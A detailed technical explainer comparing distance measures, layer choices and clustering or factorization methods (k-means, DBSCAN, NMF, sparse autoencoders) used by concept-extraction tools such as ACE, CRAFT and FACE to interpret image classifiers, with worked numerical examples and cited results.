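Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cosine distance. The table compares four points with the point (1, 0).

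| Point | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 4.24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| (6, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The point (1, 1) is much closer to (1, 0) than (10, 0) is by Euclidean distance, but cosine similarity reverses the order. Suppose the first coordinate measures stripes and the second measures metal. Then (10, 0) has the same stripes as (1, 0) with a stronger response, while (1, 1) adds some metal. Euclidean and Manhattan distance can also disagree. The point (4, 3) is closer to the origin than (6, 0) by Euclidean distance but farther by Manhattan distance, because squaring gives one large difference more weight than several smaller ones.

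One reason to prefer Euclidean distance for explaining a network is that the later layers receive the vector with its length intact. A short Euclidean distance between two vectors limits how much their class scores can differ. Cosine distance ignores length, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine distance of zero even though the network may score them very differently. However, ignoring length helps when grey padding shortens a vector without changing its direction, because the cosine distance stays the same.

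An analyst can also scale every vector to length 1 before measuring distance. The squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so both measures rank pairs from most to least alike in the same order.

### How well the distances match human judgement

Ghorbani and colleagues use Euclidean distance in place of a person's judgement. To justify this, they cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), which compared distances inside networks with a large number of human judgements.

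Zhang and colleagues took patches of photographs, 64 pixels square, and made two altered versions of each. Some alterations were blur, noise, shifts and compression. Others came from neural networks, or from programs that sharpen or colour pictures. Online workers then made 484,000 judgements of which version was closer to the original, spending about three seconds on each.

A distance measure makes the same choice by picking the version with the smaller distance. For the test patches, five people judged each pair, and the measure's score was the share of them who agreed with its choice. If four out of five preferred the blurred version, a measure that picked it scored 80%. A person choosing in the same proportions as the group would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on that pair, on average.

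| What made the choice | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 73.9% |
| AlexNet | 68.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 68.6% |
| VGG | 67.0% |
| FSIM, a hand-designed measure | 63.8% |
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| SSIM, a hand-designed measure | 63.1% |

The three networks were standard ImageNet classifiers with no training on human judgements. They closed between a third and a half of the gap between the best hand-designed measure and people. Several networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles, did about as well. Networks with random weights did only slightly better than the older measures, so the agreement with people depends on training and not just on the network's design.

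This is good evidence that trained networks capture something about how pictures look to people, but Zhang and colleagues tested a different task from ACE's. They compared two damaged copies of one patch, whereas ACE compares, for example, a wheel in one photograph with a wheel in another. They also chose small patches so that the picture's meaning would influence the answers less, but in ACE a shared meaning is much of what the analyst hopes to find.

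Zhang and colleagues also measured distance differently from ACE. They scaled the activations at each position to length 1 and compared the two patches position by position, which amounts to a cosine distance. They then combined the results from several layers, including early ones. ACE uses the Euclidean distance at a single late layer, in a network that Zhang and colleagues did not test. Ghorbani and colleagues made a more direct check by asking people whether ACE's finished clusters looked coherent, though the answers also reflect the removal of outliers.

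More accurate networks may also match people's judgments of similarity less closely. Across networks similar to AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues found that features better suited to classification tended to agree better with people (a correlation of 0.64). But Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that among newer designs, including vision transformers, better classifiers agreed less with people.

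The two results are compatible. Kumar and colleagues varied the depth, width and training time of their networks and found that agreement with people rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell. Some shallow networks, and some trained for fewer than five passes through ImageNet, agreed with people as well as the best earlier networks trained on human judgements. The decline may occur because a good classifier learns to ignore blur and noise, which people notice. If so, it may matter less for sorting wheels from doors than for judging damaged patches. Still, an analyst can't assume that a highly accurate network sorts sub-images by how they look to people just because AlexNet agreed with people fairly well.

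*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a measure needs deep features to match human preferences, and proposes an index based on linear prediction instead. Even if such an index matched human preferences perfectly, it would be the wrong measure for studying a classifier, because it would give the same clusters for every classifier. ACE uses one distance both to group sub-images as a person would and to show how the network represents them. These two purposes conflict where the network's distances don't match human judgments of similarity.

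### Choosing a layer

Early layers tend to group sub-images by colour and texture, and late layers by object. For example, given a red car door, a blue car door and a red postbox, an early layer might group the two red things, while a late layer might group the two doors. Both groupings are valid, because the network represents the sub-images differently at different layers.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried Euclidean distance in several layers of Inception-V3 and chose "mixed_8", close to the end of the network, as the best compromise between textures and objects. They don't give measurements for the layers they rejected. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used "mixed4c", about halfway through the 22-layer network GoogLeNet, in *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool for browsing ACE clusters. The user can pick another layer and rerun the whole procedure.

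Distances between sub-images at a late layer are more likely to reflect differences that affect the class scores, because a difference at an early layer may disappear before it reaches the output. For example, an early layer may separate wavy water from calm water, but later layers may represent both the same way, as water.

But the last layers may discard too much information to tell a class's parts apart. Fel and colleagues point out that a classifier must make its classes easy to separate by the final layer, and is commonly thought to do so by gradually merging the representations of pictures in the same class. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all the pictures of a class have nearly the same representation. Clustering could then no longer separate parachute canopies, cords and people.

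This argument is based on how networks are known to behave, not on measurements of the crops. Neural collapse concerns the pictures a network learned to classify, and a crop showing only sky may not look like any particular class. Such a crop could therefore stay separate from a crop of a canopy even if whole parachute pictures merge. An analyst would have to check how much merging occurs at a given layer.

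### Splitting a group at an earlier layer

CRAFT handles merging by starting at a late layer and going back to an earlier one when a group is hard to understand. The procedure uses as its starting data how strongly each pattern is present in each crop.

1. The analyst records the averaged activations of all the crops at a late layer, as a table A with one row per crop. CRAFT finds two smaller tables with no negative entries, U and W, such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W describes one pattern, and the number U(i, j) gives the strength of pattern j in crop i.
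2. The analyst looks at the crops with the highest values for each pattern. Suppose pattern j turns out to be a confusing mixture of canopies, cords and people.
3. CRAFT keeps the crops whose value for pattern j is above the 90th percentile. With 5,000 crops, that leaves the 500 that express it most.
4. It records the activations of those 500 crops at an earlier layer, where canopies and people may still be distinct, and factorizes them again. This gives sub-patterns of pattern j.
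5. If a sub-pattern is still unclear, the analyst can repeat the procedure at a layer earlier still. The result is a tree of patterns for the class.

Fel and colleagues note that ACE already performs one step of this kind. It starts with pictures that share a class, and so belong together at the output, and separates their contents at an earlier layer. An analyst using k-means could continue by clustering the members of one cluster again at an earlier layer.

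With this procedure, the analyst doesn't have to find one layer that suits every pattern, but someone still has to decide which patterns to split. Only the top 10% of crops go forward, so the sub-patterns describe the strongest examples and leave out any variant that appears only in weaker ones.

Fel and colleagues tested the sub-patterns on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In one task, people saw five crops and had to find the one from a different pattern of the same class, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% with the original patterns to 74.8% with the sub-patterns, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The others' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, and the evidence for this gain is stronger but still modest (p = 0.043).

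In the second task, people saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the original group or with the subgroup. Both audiences chose the subgroup about three quarters of the time. This is partly to be expected, because a smaller group picked for similarity will usually resemble its members more closely than the large group it came from. Splitting the same 500 crops at the original late layer might have had a similar effect. The tests show that the subgroups are somewhat easier to understand, but they don't separate the effect of using the earlier layer from the effect of splitting.

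### Whose latent space

ACE measures distance with the same network it is used to explain, but an analyst could use two different networks. For example, they could cluster the sub-images in GoogLeNet's latent space and use the clusters to explain another classifier.

Jain (2023) compared the two options in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* while building a new kind of classifier. A concept embedding model first predicts which concepts a picture contains, then uses them to predict the class. Normally, people have to label the concepts in every training picture. Jain wanted to get those labels from clusters of segments instead, so he needed the clusters before the final model existed.

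He tried two latent spaces. One came from GoogLeNet, already trained on a large collection of photographs. The other came from a network he trained on the task itself, with a design similar to the planned model's. This second network was a stand-in for the planned model, so neither latent space was strictly that model's own.

The first task was to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 5 shown side by side. The final model was right 94.7% of the time with labels from GoogLeNet's latent space and 89.8% of the time with labels from the stand-in's. An ordinary classifier without concepts reached 92.8%, and a concept embedding model with the true digits as labels reached 95.3%. The concepts the model learned from GoogLeNet's clusters also matched the actual digits better than those from the stand-in's.

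Jain wasn't surprised, because the stand-in was a very simple network trained only to add digits, and there was little reason to expect its distances to match human perception. GoogLeNet's clusters were less successful on photographs of 200 bird species. The resulting model matched the hand-labelled features better than an ordinary classifier did, but it named the birds less accurately. Jain suggests that the clusters included too much background, such as forest and sea.

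These results are about which clusters make good training labels. They don't show that GoogLeNet's latent space is better for explaining an existing classifier. Using GoogLeNet's space for that purpose has a basic flaw, because the clusters group sub-images that GoogLeNet represents alike, which may not be the ones the classifier under study represents alike. GoogLeNet might separate two typefaces of police lettering that the classifier treats as the same. It might also merge a hairline crack with a scratch, which a network trained to inspect concrete keeps apart.

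Measuring each cluster's importance to the classifier under study can reveal some of these problems. If a borrowed cluster shows something the classifier doesn't use, its importance should be low. But if the borrowed network has merged cracks with scratches, testing the mixed cluster won't separate them. A borrowed space is therefore easiest to justify when the analyst wants readable groups of sub-images and can separately test how the classifier responds to them.

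### Neighbours that look nothing alike

Ghorbani and colleagues found that a few of ACE's clusters contained sub-images with no visible connection. They considered that the method may have made a mistake in segmenting, measuring or clustering, or that the sub-images may be alike to the network but not to people. Feather and colleagues' experiment with altered noise shows that the second explanation is possible.

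None of the incoherent clusters was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes that Ghorbani and colleagues studied. This makes it less likely that ACE had found strange patterns that the network relied on heavily. It doesn't prove that the clusters were mistakes, because a network can represent two things similarly without using what they share to recognize the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues also ran into the reverse problem. ACE produced three separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high importance. They left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or the clustering split a single pattern into three.

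For the ImageNet class "tiger cat", many of GoogLeNet's clusters looked random, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the network had not formed a sensible idea of the class. Eleven pictures labelled "tiger cat" that GoogLeNet classified as tigers did appear to show tigers, so the network had learned from faulty labels, which gives their conclusion some support. The same method also gave clearly striped clusters for zebras and lionfish, which makes a general failure of the method less likely. But the method might still have failed on this class, for instance because the segments isolated the parts of a cat badly.

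When two sub-images are surprisingly close in the latent space, an analyst can compare the network's scores for them across all the classes. If the scores differ greatly, the short distance was misleading. If the scores are nearly the same, the network treats the sub-images alike, but possibly because of something the analyst added, such as a grey border or the blur from enlargement. Cutting out the same areas again as rectangular crops would remove the border. If the sub-images are then far apart, the grey border probably made them close.

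## Grouping sub-images into clusters

Once every sub-image has a latent representation and the analyst has chosen a distance measure, an algorithm groups the sub-images. ACE uses k-means, which puts every sub-image in exactly one of k clusters. Other algorithms can leave some sub-images out, arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, or describe one sub-image as a mixture of several patterns.

### k-means on six sub-images

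k-means looks for clusters C₁, …, Cₖ with centres c₁, …, cₖ that make this total as small as possible:

J = Σⱼ Σ(x in Cⱼ) ‖x − cⱼ‖²

J is the sum of the squared Euclidean distances from each sub-image to the centre of its own cluster. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose k starting centres, for example k of the sub-images at random.
2. Assign each sub-image to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the sub-images assigned to it.
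4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sub-image changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J, and there are a finite number of ways to divide up the sub-images, so the algorithm always stops. It may stop before reaching the lowest possible J.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the analyst has six sub-images. Three show tyres, at T1 = (0, 1), T2 = (0, 2) and T3 = (1, 1), and three show police lettering, at L1 = (6, 5), L2 = (7, 5) and L3 = (6, 6). The analyst sets k = 2 and happens to start with both centres on tyres, at T1 and T2.

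| Round | Clusters after step 2 | Centres after step 3 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1, T3 and T2, L1, L2, L3 | (0.5, 1) and (4.75, 4.5) | 40.25 |
| 2 | T1, T2, T3 and L1, L2, L3 | (1/3, 4/3) and (19/3, 16/3) | 2.67 |

In the first round, the lettering is slightly closer to T2 than to T1, so it joins T2's cluster. The three letters shift that cluster's centre away from T2, which rejoins the other tyres in the second round. A third round changes nothing. Starting from any other pair of the six points gives the same two clusters.

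### ACE's recipe

Ghorbani and colleagues run k-means with k = 25 on the roughly 7,250 segments of a class, so the average cluster has about 290 segments. They then keep only the 40 segments nearest each centre, which leaves at most 1,000 segments and discards at least 86% of the original set.

This trimming makes the clusters look more uniform than they were after k-means. Suppose a cluster contains 200 wheels and 90 headlamps. Its centre lies closer to the wheels, so the 40 nearest segments will probably all be wheels. Trimming then discards the headlamps, even though they might have formed a good cluster of their own. Fel and colleagues object to ACE partly because of how much information it may lose at this step.

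After the trimming, Ghorbani and colleagues remove clusters that come from only one or a few pictures and clusters with very few members. To balance the two requirements, they keep a cluster if it meets any one of three rules. With 50 discovery images, these are:

- The segments come from more than half of the pictures, so at least 26.
- The segments come from more than a quarter of the pictures, so at least 13, and the cluster has more members than there are pictures, so at least 51.
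- The cluster has more than twice as many members as there are pictures, so at least 101.

A cluster trimmed to 40 members can never meet the second or third rule, so only the first rule has any effect if the rules apply after trimming, as the order of the description suggests. The other two make sense only if they apply to the members a cluster had before trimming.

But the third rule is very lenient. An average cluster, with 290 members, passes it easily, however few pictures the members come from. A single picture yields about 145 segments, so one photograph of a van on a large lawn could supply all or nearly all of the grass segments a cluster needs to pass. The separate ban on clusters from "one or a few" pictures should exclude such a cluster, but Ghorbani and colleagues don't say how many pictures count as a few.

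The choice affects what it means for a cluster to be typical of the class. For example, a cluster of 290 segments from 12 pictures passes under one reading and fails under the other. An analyst who wants class-typical clusters can avoid the problem by counting how many pictures the 40 remaining segments come from, since those are the segments people will look at.

The settings also vary between uses of the method. In *ACE*, the software for the paper, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues give an example command that uses GoogLeNet and its layer "mixed4c", not the paper's network and layer. Later work has kept k-means but changed its input. *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024), for instance, clusters the averaged activations of segments at several layers of a network. Its segment sizes follow each layer's receptive field more closely than ACE's do.

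### How many clusters

The analyst cannot choose k by minimizing J, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every sub-image has its own cluster.

With k = 3 in the example, the lowest possible J falls from 2.67 to 1.83, but the third cluster only splits a good group. Starting from T1, T3 and L1, k-means separates T3 from the other two tyres. Starting from T1, L1 and L2, it keeps the tyres together and separates L2 from the other letters. Both results have the same J, and so do two others. An analyst who ran k-means once might therefore conclude that the network distinguishes two kinds of tyre, or two kinds of lettering, depending on the random start.

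k-means can also get stuck at a worse result. If T1 forms one cluster, T2 and T3 form another and the letters form the third, J is 2.33, but no sub-image is closer to another cluster's centre than to its own, so the algorithm stops. Running k-means many times and keeping the result with the lowest J solves this problem. It doesn't help to choose between results with equal J.

One common guide to k is the silhouette score. For each sub-image, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

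s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when the sub-image sits well inside its cluster and close to 0 when it could as easily belong to the next one. (A sub-image alone in its cluster scores 0.) In the example, the average score is 0.84 with two clusters and 0.47 with three, so the silhouette favours two.

Real segments rarely form such clear groups, and the best k probably differs between classes. Ghorbani and colleagues used k = 25 for all 100 classes but suggest tuning the settings for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer patterns than a city scene.

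ACE's three clusters of wavy, calm and shiny ocean may be the result of too large a k. Such duplicates clutter the explanation, and they can also make ACE discard a common pattern. Suppose 45 of the 50 discovery images show the sea, but each kind of surface appears in only 15 of them. A single sea cluster would meet the rule of appearing in more than half the images, but none of the three smaller clusters does. If they don't meet either of the other two rules, ACE would discard all three, and the explanation would leave out the sea.

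If k is too small, clusters mix different visual parts, and the trimming may then hide the mixture. Splitting one part across several clusters is easier to notice, because the analyst can see three clusters of ocean. This is a reason to start with k somewhat too large and then merge clusters that are close together.

### Leaving sub-images out and merging in stages

k-means has to put every sub-image somewhere, even one that resembles nothing else. Suppose the analyst adds a seventh sub-image at (3, 4), showing a passer-by's elbow. It is slightly closer to the lettering's centre than to the tyres', so it joins the lettering and drags the centre from about (6.33, 5.33) to (5.5, 5). ACE would then try to remove it for being far from the centre, but it has already moved the centre.

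Density-based algorithms can leave some sub-images unassigned. The best known, DBSCAN, uses a radius and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within the radius, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other point within the radius of a core point joins that point's cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise and leaves them unassigned.

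With a radius of 1.1 and a minimum of three points, DBSCAN treats T1 as a core point because T2 and T3 are each at a distance of 1. L1 is a core point for the same reason. DBSCAN therefore finds the tyres and the lettering without being given the number of clusters, and it labels the elbow as noise.

But the radius matters as much as k does in k-means. With a radius of 0.9, all seven sub-images are noise, and with a radius of 6.5, they form one cluster. The same radius also has to suit every pattern in the class. Segments of clear sky may have almost identical representations, while segments of dogs' faces differ in breed, pose and lighting. A radius small enough to separate sky from sea may leave most of the faces as noise.

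OPTICS, the algorithm that SPACE uses for its tiles, addresses this problem. It orders the points so that neighbours follow one another, and records how far it has to reach to add each new point. A run of short distances marks a dense region, even if the distances in another cluster are all twice as long.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried DBSCAN but got their best results from k-means with trimming. They don't say how they judged the results or which settings they used for DBSCAN, so their choice isn't strong evidence against density-based clustering. They also tried affinity propagation, which selects representative sub-images and doesn't need their number set in advance. It usually produced between 30 and 70 clusters, which they then merged with hierarchical clustering.

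Hierarchical clustering, in its most common form, starts with every sub-image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. If the distance between two clusters is the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other, the six original sub-images merge at distances of 1, 1, 1.21, 1.21 and 7.26. The jump in distance at the last merge suggests stopping at two clusters, but the analyst can use the record of merges to examine the clusters at any earlier or later step.

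This would be useful for the ocean clusters. They might be separate at one level and form a single cluster at a slightly higher one, with sky joining only at a much higher level. The analyst could then report "ocean, with three varieties" instead of choosing between one cluster and three. The levels only describe distances, though, so they can't show whether the later layers treat the three surfaces as the same thing.

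The method needs the distance between every pair of sub-images, about 26 million distances for the 7,250 segments of one class. A computer can handle that many, but the number of distances grows with the square of the number of sub-images.

### Sub-images that show several things

All these algorithms put a sub-image in at most one cluster at a given level, but CRAFT's non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can find several patterns in the same sub-image.

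It approximates A, the table of the crops' latent representations, by UWᵀ, where each row of U gives the amounts of the patterns in one crop and each column of W is a pattern. To find U and W, CRAFT solves

minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

Suppose a layer has three activations, the tyre pattern is (2, 1, 0) and the road pattern is (0, 1, 3). A crop with the representation (1.5, 1.25, 1.5) is 0.75 of the tyre pattern plus 0.5 of the road pattern, so NMF can record both amounts. If k-means had these two patterns as its centres, it would assign the crop to the tyre cluster, because the squared distance is 2.56 to the tyre pattern and 4.56 to the road pattern. That assignment would not record that the crop also contains some of the road pattern.

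Because U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0, patterns can only be added together. Without these conditions, a method could describe a crop as two dogs' heads minus some grass, which might be accurate but would be hard to picture. Fel and colleagues also expect the conditions to push many entries to zero, so that each crop contains only a few patterns.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that k-means solves the same kind of problem, but requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In the six-point example, the rows of U for the tyres are (1, 0), the rows for the lettering are (0, 1), and the columns of W are the two centres. Each row of UWᵀ is then the centre of the corresponding sub-image's cluster, so ‖A − UWᵀ‖² equals J.

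This condition makes the columns of U orthogonal, meaning that any two of them have a dot product of zero. For columns j and l, the dot product is

Σᵢ U(i, j) U(i, l).

Each row of U has only one non-zero entry, so every term in the dot product of two different columns is zero. A column's dot product with itself is the number of members in its cluster, which is 3 for both clusters in the example. Dividing each column by √3 would therefore make UᵀU the identity matrix.

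The columns of W don't have to be orthogonal. The dot product of the two centres is (1/3)(19/3) + (4/3)(16/3) = 83/9, or about 9.2. Fel, Boutin and colleagues say in passing that NMF becomes equivalent to k-means if the table of patterns is orthogonal, but their own formula requires the table of amounts to be orthogonal instead.

Even with the condition on the right table, orthogonal NMF isn't exactly equivalent to k-means. If U has no negative entries and its columns are orthogonal, each row can have at most one non-zero entry, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Each sub-image therefore contains at most one pattern, but in any amount. For example, one pattern could exactly represent sub-images at (1, 0) and (10, 0), in amounts of 1 and 10, even though the distance between them in k-means is 9. Orthogonal NMF therefore groups sub-images by direction, much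 as cosine distance does. It is equivalent to k-means only if all the amounts within each cluster are also equal.

### What each method gains and loses

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared k-means and NMF with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds orthogonal patterns that account for as much of the variation in the data as possible, and it allows negative amounts of each pattern. They applied all three methods to the penultimate layer of three networks, for ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50. Lower is better in every column except the share of zeros.

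| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in U | Instability | Mismatch with the real distribution | Distance from real representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

(Fel, Boutin and colleagues define the second measure as the share of entries that are *not* zero, but the numbers only make sense the other way round. k-means has one non-zero entry per row, so 0.95 corresponds to 20 clusters.)

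PCA reconstructs the representations best, which is mathematically guaranteed, and k-means does worst because it replaces each sub-image's representation with a cluster centre. NMF comes close to PCA while using fewer patterns per sub-image. The ranking was the same for the other two networks.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that PCA may also miss a pattern that is present in every example, such as a dog's head in the dog class, because a pattern that never varies doesn't add to the variance. PCA can reconstruct negative activations, too, at a layer where the network never produces any. They conclude that NMF offers the best balance. They also found that the last part of ResNet50 tended to score better on the measures than earlier parts.

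However, k-means was the most stable of the three methods on all three networks. Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested stability by running each method on different subsets of the pictures, matching up the resulting patterns and measuring the cosine distance between matched patterns. This test doesn't measure how much the patterns change when only the random start changes.

Using cosine distance may also make k-means look better than it is, because centres from a single class can point in similar directions even when the clusters are far apart. In the six-point example, the tyres and the lettering are clearly separate, but the cosine distance between their centres is only 0.19. A distance of 0.08 is therefore weaker evidence for k-means than it seems, unless the centres within one run are much further apart than that.

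None of these measures shows whether people can understand the patterns or whether the network's decision depends on them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Fel, Boutin and colleagues fit a fourth method, the sparse autoencoder, into the same formula. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the latent representations of the network under study. Its first part, the encoder, turns a representation into a list of amounts, only a few of which may be nonzero. Its second part multiplies the amounts by a table of patterns to rebuild the representation. In symbols, U = ψ(A), where ψ is the encoder, and training adjusts both ψ and W to make UWᵀ close to A.

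NMF must solve a small optimization problem to find how much of each pattern a new sub-image contains, while an autoencoder calculates this in one pass. An autoencoder can also learn more patterns than the layer has activations. This may be necessary if the network represents many patterns as overlapping combinations of the same units, which is called superposition. ResNet50 has 2,048 activations at its penultimate layer, but 25 patterns for each of 1,000 classes would make 25,000 patterns.

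The extra freedom can make the learned patterns unstable. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that autoencoders of the same design, trained on similar data, could learn sharply different patterns. They made the results much more stable by requiring every pattern to be a weighted average of real latent representations. A version that let patterns depart slightly from these averages rebuilt the representations about as well as the best ordinary autoencoders.

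A k-means centre is also an average of real representations, which may be one reason k-means was so stable in the earlier comparison. Averaging over many sub-images keeps the centre within the region where the data lie, so replacing some of the pictures can't move it far.

### When the data allow several answers

Different runs can disagree because the algorithm got stuck at a poor solution or because several clusterings fit the data equally well. In the second case, more runs or a better algorithm won't resolve the disagreement.

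Suppose three crops have the representations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and the analyst uses NMF with two patterns. One solution has the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which might be pure tyre and pure road, and the crops contain them in the amounts (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). Another has the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2), which would then be a tyre with some road and a road with some tyre, in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (⅓, ⅓). Both solutions reproduce the crops perfectly and contain no negative numbers, but they would lead to different descriptions of the class.

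The ambiguity disappears if the analyst adds crops at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because negative numbers aren't allowed, only a pattern of the form (c, 0) can produce the first crop, and only one of the form (0, c) can produce the second. This fixes the patterns except for their scale, which doesn't matter because doubling a pattern and halving its amounts produces the same crops.

The same reasoning works with more patterns. The solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the patterns, if each pattern appears alone in at least one crop and each has at least one activation that responds to no other pattern. Small crops make the first condition more likely to hold because they more often show only one thing. The second condition depends on the network and would fail under superposition.

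The analyst can't easily check either condition without already knowing the patterns. Another way to choose between the solutions is to add a requirement beyond reconstructing the data. *FACE* also requires the patterns to preserve the network's predictions. It cites a result by Locatello and others that, in general, a method can't find meaningful hidden factors without labels unless it builds in some assumption about them.

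### Patterns that preserve the predictions

A small reconstruction error can greatly change a prediction. Suppose the layers after the chosen one give one activation a weight of 50 and another a weight of zero. An error of 0.1 in the first activation changes the class score by 5, while an error of 1 in the second has no effect. NMF penalizes the second error a hundred times more, because it squares each error without accounting for the later layers.

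*FACE* adds a term to the NMF objective that does:

minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q) subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here p is the list of class probabilities the network calculates from the real representations, and q is the list it calculates from the reconstructed ones. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets how much the predictions count compared with the reconstruction error.

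The later layers now affect the patterns, so the usual rules for solving NMF no longer work. *FACE* instead takes small steps that reduce the total, updating U and W in turn and setting any negative entries to zero. It starts from a decomposition of A rather than random numbers, which makes the process faster and more stable.

In the test on correctly classified pictures, ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, still classified every picture correctly when given the reconstructions from *FACE*. When given CRAFT's reconstructions, it classified only 40% of the train pictures correctly. The next table gives the average KL divergence for *FACE*, CRAFT and ICE, an earlier method that applies NMF to each position of the feature map. COCO is a set of pictures of everyday scenes, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, here in four classes for hair colour and hats.

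| Pictures | Network | ICE | CRAFT | *FACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO | ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO | MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA | ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

*FACE* had the lowest divergence every time, though on ImageNet with ResNet-34 it was only slightly ahead of CRAFT. Its reconstruction error was always higher than ICE's, and in two of the six rows higher than CRAFT's too, because FACE also gives weight to the predictions.

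A low KL divergence also limits how much the probabilities can change. The absolute differences between the two lists add up to at most √(2 × KL), and the largest possible total is 2. For ImageNet with ResNet-34, the limit is √0.44, or about 0.66 on average, so the probabilities could still change noticeably. For CelebA, it is about 0.2, so they can change much less.

*FACE* also did better on a test that removes patterns from the representations in order of importance. Scores are higher when accuracy falls faster, and *FACE* scored 0.891 for ImageNet with ResNet-34, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. Some of this advantage is probably built in, because *FACE* fits its patterns to the predictions and the test measures how much the predictions depend on those patterns.

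The same tests varied the number of patterns per class from 5 to 50. Scores on ImageNet and COCO improved sharply up to 25 patterns and only a little after that. CRAFT uses 25 patterns and ACE uses 25 clusters, but the result supports CRAFT's choice more directly. The two methods may need different numbers because k-means represents each sub-image with a single cluster, while NMF can combine several patterns.

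The best λ depends on the dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a value as small as 0.00001 helped, and values above about 1,000 made the patterns much worse at accounting for the predictions. On CelebA, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000, perhaps because it is easier to match probabilities for four classes than for hundreds.

The extra term can change what the analyst concludes. For the rabbit class, CRAFT's most important pattern showed heads, while that of *FACE* showed fur on the body. *FACE* presents this as evidence that the network relies on fur. Its patterns preserve the network's predictions better than CRAFT's do, which supports that reading. But many sets of patterns could preserve the predictions about equally well, and some might rank the head first. An analyst could test the claim by covering the head in some pictures and the body in others.

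*FACE* also includes no study with human viewers, so it is unclear whether people find the new patterns easier or harder to understand. A pattern that helps preserve the predictions may combine things that people would not think to put together.

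## Testing which clusters are typical and which affect the prediction

### Counting pictures

Suppose an analyst has clusters of sub-images from 50 pictures of police vans and wants to know which are typical of the class. They collect 50 pictures of other vehicles, cut them up in the same way and count how many pictures in each set contain each cluster's pattern.

| Pattern | Police vans | Other vehicles | Share of the pictures with this pattern that show police vans |
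|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45/85 = 53% |
| Police emblem | 30 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 30/31 = 97% |

Both patterns are frequent in the class, but only the emblem is distinctive of it. ACE's frequency filters would keep both, because they use only the discovery images.

The percentages in the last column depend on how many other pictures the analyst collects. With 2,500 pictures of other vehicles and the same rates, 50 would contain an emblem and 2,000 a road. The emblem's share would fall to 30/80, or 38%, and the road's to 2%. Dividing the rate among police vans by the rate among other vehicles avoids this. Roads are 0.90/0.80 ≈ 1.1 times as common in pictures of police vans as in the others, and emblems are 0.60/0.02 = 30 times as common. The figure of 30 is rough because only one picture of another vehicle contains an emblem. Two more such pictures would lower it to 10.

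The choice of comparison pictures has an even larger effect on which parts count as distinctive. A road is highly distinctive of police vans if the comparison pictures show cats and teapots, while the emblem hardly distinguishes the vans from police cars.

Counting how often a cluster appears in other classes also requires a limit on distance. If every sub-image is assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre, a cat's ear will be assigned to one of the police-van clusters, and those clusters will seem common in every class. The analyst could count a sub-image only if it lies within the distance from the centre that contains, say, 95% of the cluster's own members.

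Neither count shows whether the network uses the pattern. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. Grass may account for much of the network's activity, yet may not be necessary for recognizing the dog. To test this, the analyst has to vary how much of the pattern is present and measure how the class score changes.

### The TCAV score

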